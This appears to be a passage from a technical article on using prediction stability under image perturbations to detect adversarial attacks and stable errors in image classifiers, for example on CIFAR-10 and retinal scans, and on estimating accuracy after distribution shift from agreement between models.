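Stability should help more when confidence is misleading. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent (PGD). Here AUROC measures how well a score separates clean images from attacked ones.

| L-infinity ε | Confidence | Consistency score | Embedding drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 4/255 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

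The AUROC for confidence falls below 0.5 because the attack makes the network more confident in the wrong class than it usually is in the right one. This somewhat understates how useful confidence can be. At 8/255, a defender who treated unusually high confidence as suspicious would get an AUROC of 0.98, better than the consistency score. But the defender would have to expect such an attack, and at 2/255 the same rule gives only 0.63. Embedding drift, which measures how far the six operators move the output of the network's second-to-last layer, worked better than the consistency score at every radius.

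These attacks ignored the detector. Kalita and Singh also tested an attacker who knows the six operators and tries to make the wrong prediction stable under them. A weight λ sets how much the attacker values stability.

| ε | λ | Successful attacks | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
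| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

Kalita and Singh conclude that this attacker can fool the network or stay stable, but can rarely do both. Missing the attacks behind the AUROC of 0.05 does little harm, because 91% of them failed to cause an error. The row with λ = 1 at 8/255 is more worrying, because most attacks still succeed and detection is considerably weaker. A stronger attack might do better, and Kalita and Singh do not claim adversarial robustness.

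Random noise also makes networks overconfident. On the four types of noise in CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the consistency score was 0.05 to 0.11 better than the margin at separating correct from incorrect predictions. Blur was the most useful operator, probably because it removes some of the noise, so a prediction that depended on the noise is likely to change. But on images that were already blurred, the consistency score did worse than the margin.

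Kalita and Singh trained a small model to combine stability with confidence. On noisy images, adding stability raised the model's AUROC by 0.13 when the training data included labelled examples of the same corruption, and by 0.067 when it included other kinds of noise instead. Training on every corruption except noise reduced the gain to 0.002. They conclude that stability helps only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the consistency score beat the margin on noisy images without any such training. But a company would still need to know that its images were noisy to have a reason to prefer that score.

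### Stable but wrong

The retinal scans, from a dataset called OCTMNIST, are a clear example of stable errors. One network, ResNet-18 with only its last layer trained on the scans, had 62.9% accuracy and 91.3% label stability. In terms of the five cells, consistency is a + d and clean accuracy is a + b, so

share that is wrong and stable = d = C − A + b ≥ C − A.

At least 28.4% of its predictions were therefore wrong and stable, averaged over the six operators. The 2-degree rotation left these small images unchanged, so it could not change any prediction. Averaged over the other five operators, label stability is about 89.6%, and at least 26.7% of predictions are still wrong and stable.

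Kalita and Singh first considered whether the network's earlier layers were unsuited to retinal scans because they had been trained on ordinary photographs. But a ResNet-18 trained only on the scans reached 75.3% accuracy and 95.3% label stability, so at least 20% of its predictions were also stable but wrong.

This is partly because the classes had different frequencies in the training and test data. Drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training scans but 25% of the test scans. The original network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its errors on them were as stable as its other predictions. Kalita and Singh adjusted the class scores for the new frequencies. Across 33 evaluations, this raised the average share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. The gap between accuracy and the average consistency score shrank by about 40%.

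When researchers removed 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the CIFAR-10 training data, a network trained on the remaining data recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but label stability for these classes was still 82%.

The retinal scans also show how the bound on combined label stability can fail in practice. On validation scans with the same class frequencies as the training data, the original network's accuracy was 0.128 below its average consistency score. If the average score was about the same on the validation and test scans, validation accuracy was about 80%. With that accuracy and the 91.3% label stability on the test scans, the bound gives a range of about 71% to 80% for combined label stability. The true value on the test scans is below this range, because it can't exceed the network's accuracy on them, which was 62.9%.

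### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

To use the bound after a shift, an evaluator needs to estimate accuracy on the new inputs. One simple estimate is average confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that an average of 0.9 should correspond to about 90% accuracy if confidence is well calibrated, but that a shift can make confidence exceed accuracy. Another method, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled data to set a confidence cut-off so that the share of images above it equals the accuracy. The share of new images above the same cut-off is then the accuracy estimate.

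*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the share of inputs on which two models make the same prediction. Like consistency, this agreement can be computed without labels.

Across many networks, accuracy on the original data often predicts accuracy on shifted data through a straight line, after both are transformed with Φ⁻¹:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = s · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + t.

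Finding the slope s and the intercept t would normally require labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that when this relation holds, agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line, so an evaluator can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy. For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had s = 0.870 and t = −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on clean images, this line gives an estimated accuracy of 88.3% in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

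ALine-D, a more elaborate version of the method, also uses each network's agreement with the others and needs at least three networks. The table shows the average error of its estimates in percentage points.

| New data | ALine-D | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 4.47 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of similar images | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 |
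| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 |
| Cancer tissue | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 |
| Wildlife cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 |

On the last two datasets, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. Evaluators can detect this failure without labels by checking how well a line fits the agreement data, which is an advantage over methods based on confidence. But a good fit doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Agreement on CIFAR-10.2 followed a line almost perfectly, but its slope differed from that of the accuracy line, and the average error was almost four points.

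The models must also make sufficiently different errors. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this for large pretrained models that need only light further training. Starting the last layer from different random values produced enough variety, but when only the order of the training data changed, the models still agreed too often on shifted data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error of the accuracy estimates was 14.6% of the true accuracy with different starting values and 37.0% with different data orders.

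Theory supports only part of the pattern. In the model that *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) analyses, the lines for accuracy and agreement have the same slope but can have different intercepts, so even a perfect fit to agreement could give a biased estimate of accuracy. Higher accuracy on the original data can also go with lower accuracy on the new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found this in networks trained on handwritten digits, coloured so that colour partly predicted the label, when enough of the training labels were wrong.

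A lower bound on accuracy is more useful than an estimate for guaranteeing combined label stability. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) improves a method that searches for a second classifier that disagrees with the first as much as possible on the new inputs, and uses the disagreement to bound the first classifier's error. If such a bound showed that accuracy was at least 70%, and consistency on the same inputs were 79%, combined label stability would be at least 49%. This figure would still depend on the method's assumptions about the shift, which the company can't fully check without labels.
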